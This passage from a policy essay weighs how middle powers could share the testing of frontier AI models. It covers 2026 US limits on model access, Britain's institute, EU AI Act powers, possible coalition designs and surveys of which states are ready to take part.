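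The US government became more involved over the following months. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The same month, according to Semafor, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, and the president signed an order creating nominally voluntary reviews of new models. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White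 House is now deciding who gets access*.

In September the restrictions reached Britain. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, and a senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

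The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a Telegraph story of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper stories, but the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1, so its testers probably lacked early access for longer.

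Britain had agreements with both companies, a three-year record and a staff that developers respected. It still lost access at the request of a government that was party to neither agreement. Kenya or Malaysia would have had much less to bargain with. A state that relied on British testing would also have lost its warnings, with no say in the dispute.

### What could win access

Voluntary agreements are the usual route, and developers benefit from them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which amounts to free quality control. A shared body could offer similar testing in languages that developers test poorly. For example, a company that wants to sell a chatbot in Nigeria has a reason to find out beforehand whether it writes convincing scam messages in Hausa.

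A consent letter like ZAZIBONA's would spare a developer ten separate contracts. To reduce the risk of a leak, the body could keep the model with its own central team and send members only the model's answers. The body would still have no remedy if the developer refused access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, states that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British AI safety.

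Market size gives states another means of persuasion. The ten states in the example have a combined output of about $8.4 trillion, more than a quarter of the American economy, so a company would be reluctant to lose access to them. But closing the market would hurt their own citizens and businesses first, and a developer might doubt that ten governments would carry out the threat together. In June, Anthropic took two flagship models offline to comply with the American directive, which suggests that an order from a developer's home government can outweigh market pressure.

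A developer can also satisfy a foreign government with paperwork alone. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that AI rules spread less easily than data protection rules did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to meet European privacy law and then used the same systems everywhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for the countries that require them. Other researchers reply that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it follow them worldwide.

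The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If a developer refuses, the Office can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. They apply mainly to models sold in Europe, so they are less useful for gaining access to unreleased models.

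Anton Leicht, a policy writer, doubts that the European Union would use these powers if they became a real burden, because developers could call on the US government for help. Even if it did, a state outside the Union could not demand access under European law and would depend on the AI Office publishing its findings. No other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

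A shared testing body could learn something about dangerous capabilities without anyone's permission by testing open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Such tests would therefore give the body a delayed view of what the leading companies' models can do.

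But criminals can download open-weight models too, so testing one can't delay its release. A government could still use the result to decide which hospitals and power companies to help first. If the institute's estimate holds, governments would also have learned from such a test in late 2026 roughly what a restricted model could do in the spring.

### Four ways to organise the work

States that want to share testing can rely on one strong institute, divide the work among national teams, form a small coalition that others can join, or set up a centre under a regional body. The table shows who would control each arrangement.

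| Design | Who runs the models | Who can block a test | If the leading state leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One strong institute | That institute, in practice Britain's | Its government, the developer, or the developer's government | Testing stops for everyone else |
| Work-sharing | Each national team for its own language or risk | Nobody, for released models | Its languages or risks go untested |
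| Small coalition open to others | A joint team in one member state | A large minority, under weighted voting | Bills rise, but the team can continue |
| Centre under a regional body | The centre's staff | One member, where consensus applies | The centre survives in law, perhaps without money |

Relying on Britain is the cheapest option and gives access to the best testers. Britain would also have a motive to keep helping. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to act as an honest broker on AI safety, since it belongs to neither AI superpower, and to help British testing companies win business. But Britain would choose which risks to test, and its priorities are hacking and biological weapons, so a Kiswahili fraud test would probably rank low. The other governments would also learn little about running tests themselves, so they would be no better prepared if Britain stopped helping.

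Work-sharing solves the problem of who chooses what to test, because each state tests what worries it. It can also continue through political quarrels, since no member needs another's consent to test a public chatbot. But if each of the ten states kept two engineers, the group would employ twenty instead of twelve and pay $1.4 million a year more. Rwanda would have to pay $360,000 for its two engineers, compared with $9,000 for its share of the joint budget. Separate teams would also probably use different settings and so get different scores for the same model, as happened in the pilot.

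Work-sharing also suits some subjects better than others. Tests on fraud and medical advice are easy to divide by language, but a hacking test needs one team in charge, as ELDO's rocket did.

In a small coalition, a joint team could run every model on the same settings, while members write the tasks in their own languages and check the scores. Each member could also lead on one kind of harm, as Adan and colleagues recommend for the Network's tests. Four or five states could start under a memorandum of understanding, with a binding promise of several years' funding. The rest could join later by paying or by contributing a language.

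The main risk is that the coalition becomes a club of rich states. A member that pays $1.4 million will want more votes than one that pays $9,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has suggested tiered membership for the International Network, so that states with different capacities could take part on different terms. Tiers make a coalition easier to start, because the founders don't have to wait for everyone to be ready, but they could also make unequal roles permanent. Kenya already had something like a lower-tier role in the joint tests, where it wrote tasks but ran no models.

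The rules for moving up therefore matter more than the number of tiers. The coalition could give any state that maintains a language test a vote on which tests to run, however much it pays, and use weighted votes only for the budget. That would protect the large payers' money without letting them alone decide which harms to test for.

A centre under a regional body would include more countries and have more legitimacy. Officials in Laos or Lesotho might trust a test more if their own regional organisation had run it. The African institute that Segun and colleagues proposed would be a centre of this kind if the African Union took it on. Such a centre would also have a legal basis for signing contracts and employing people, which a coalition without a treaty would have to get from its host.

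However, the centre would inherit the regional body's way of making decisions and raising money. It could lose years to delays over its budget or director, as the African Medicines Agency did, and miss several generations of models. A coalition could avoid much of this delay by starting outside the regional body and offering it the results, as ZAZIBONA's regulators did when they began without waiting for their ministers.

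Agreeing on a host for a coalition's joint team should be easier than it was for ASEAN's health centre. The team needs only one office, and with eighteen staff, it gives members little reason to compete for the jobs. Developers would care where it was located mainly if it tested unreleased models.

### Calls for a middle-power coalition

A middle power is a state with considerable technical ability and diplomatic influence but no AI company comparable to the leading American and Chinese ones. In April 2026 Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five cloud companies that control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The September dispute tested how far Britain could do both, because it wants to lead a group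 of countries that need independent tests while its own tests depend on American companies.

Canadian advocates have been more ambitious. In June, officials and policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss an international AI safety report overseen by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, several of them wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser argued that a coalition was necessary because "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development on his own.

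The participants spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge whom they represented. One reported that people working at leading AI companies had privately asked middle powers to do more. That may be true, but the same companies complied when the White House made requests. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called that week for a coalition led by the United States. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, even though he was the person best placed to lead a separate coalition.

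In November, the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it will hold the G20 presidency. A convention could oblige developers to submit their models for testing, which no coalition of testers can do. But it would need the United States and China to take part, and countries would have to sign and ratify it.

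China has meanwhile helped to create a different organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its purposes include safe AI development. If it starts to test models, some of the states that a middle-power coalition would want to recruit might already have an alternative and hesitate to pay for both.

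Researchers at Oxford University have proposed that middle powers build advanced AI models together, a different and far more expensive aim than testing them. The testing body budgeted above rents sixteen processors, while a company training a frontier model uses tens of thousands or more. A successful joint model would give its owners something to bargain with and a model whose internal workings they could inspect freely. It would do little to help them learn whether the chatbots their citizens already use are safe, and the group would have a commercial interest in the market it was testing.

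### Whether middle powers should try to influence AI development

Leicht challenges these proposals most directly in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that AI safety advocates try to use middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that this cannot work. In his view, the United States will not let another country dictate what it does on AI, and foreign regulation of technology companies works best when politicians hardly notice it, whereas they now follow it closely.

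Leicht also thinks the effort does harm because it lets American opponents of AI regulation dismiss safety concerns as European ideas. He argues that advocates in the middle powers also lose credibility when they ask their governments to use scarce influence on a global mission with indirect benefits at home. He wants them to work instead on how countries deploy AI, including protecting people against criminals who use it, preparing for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to foreign companies, and developing defensive technology. He thinks middle powers might affect AI development later, but only if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

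Much of this fits the events of 2026. The White House decided when Britain could see American models, and Britain could not overrule it. A shared testing body meant to make developers delay or redesign their models would face the same problem, and ten governments with few direct ties to the developers would probably do no better than Britain.

But testing released models is mostly the kind of work Leicht recommends. A Malaysian bank that learns which chatbots refuse to write scam messages in Malay can buy a safer one, whatever happens in California. The protection against misuse that he proposes also needs tests, because a government can't plan its defences well without some idea of what attackers' tools can do. The April evaluation of Mythos was useful to other governments even though it gave them no control over the model. The cost, $5 million a year split among ten members, would hardly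 require them to sacrifice their national interests.

Leicht's warning about scarce talent is harder to answer. A country with five people who can test AI models might get more from them inside its cybersecurity agency than on a joint team abroad. Sending them could still be worthwhile if each engineer returned after two years with experience of testing a dozen models, because the country would gain skills it could not easily have developed alone. If the engineers left for private companies instead, the country would have paid for their training and lost them.

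His pessimism about access is also slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The White House reversed its request to the companies in October, though the reasons aren't public and the companies may have wanted the change. Britain kept its access on American terms, after American agencies had asserted their right to test first. A coalition might get access on the same terms if it asked for a model a week or two before release and accepted that American testers would already have seen it. That would be enough time to run a prepared fraud test in ten languages, though probably too little for the developer to fix much.

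### Which states could join now

Two surveys published in the second half of 2026 give a rough idea of which countries are ready. The World Internet Conference, based in China, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Writers from Chinese institutions produced the report, with contributors from elsewhere. The assessors looked for what they called relatively stable arrangements in each area.

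| Area | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Safety research and measuring risk | Nearly half | 11 |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40 per cent | At most 9 |
| Controls that limit what a deployed system can do | About one-fifth | 5 |

Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is the closest of these to the work of a testing body. Countries are better at writing standards than at checking whether a model meets them. High-income countries were more ready overall. The assessment rests on public documents, so it may miss a capable team that publishes little and credit one that exists mainly on paper. It also warns against treating it as a ranking or drawing conclusions about countries outside the sample.

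Schwab and colleagues studied the laws and policies in place by 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. The paper is a working draft and its figures may change.

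This means a shared body's findings could end up with offices that can't act on them. But the same study found that where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on the organisations that use or sell AI, such as banks, online platforms and public buyers, many of which existing regulators already supervise. A bank regulator in Nairobi may have no authority over OpenAI, but it can ask a Kenyan bank why it chose a chatbot that failed a published fraud test. Test results for released products would therefore be more useful to most governments today than early access to models whose developers they can't regulate.

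Of the ten states in the worked budget, Singapore, Australia and South Korea look most ready, because they ran models in the joint tests. Canada has an institute and money but less recorded experience. Kenya and Nigeria would have a use for the results because they are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI developers in the sample of twenty. So would Vietnam, whose AI law is already in force. Malaysia could pass the results on through ASEAN's network. Rwanda and the Philippines would probably start by contributing languages.

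Three or four of these states could start by supplying engineers, and nearly all could supply native speakers at $30 an hour. Each state would also need an official at home who reads the results and has a purchasing or licensing decision to make. Governments could appoint these officials before the body tests its first model. If few did, the founders would have good reason to test in fewer languages.
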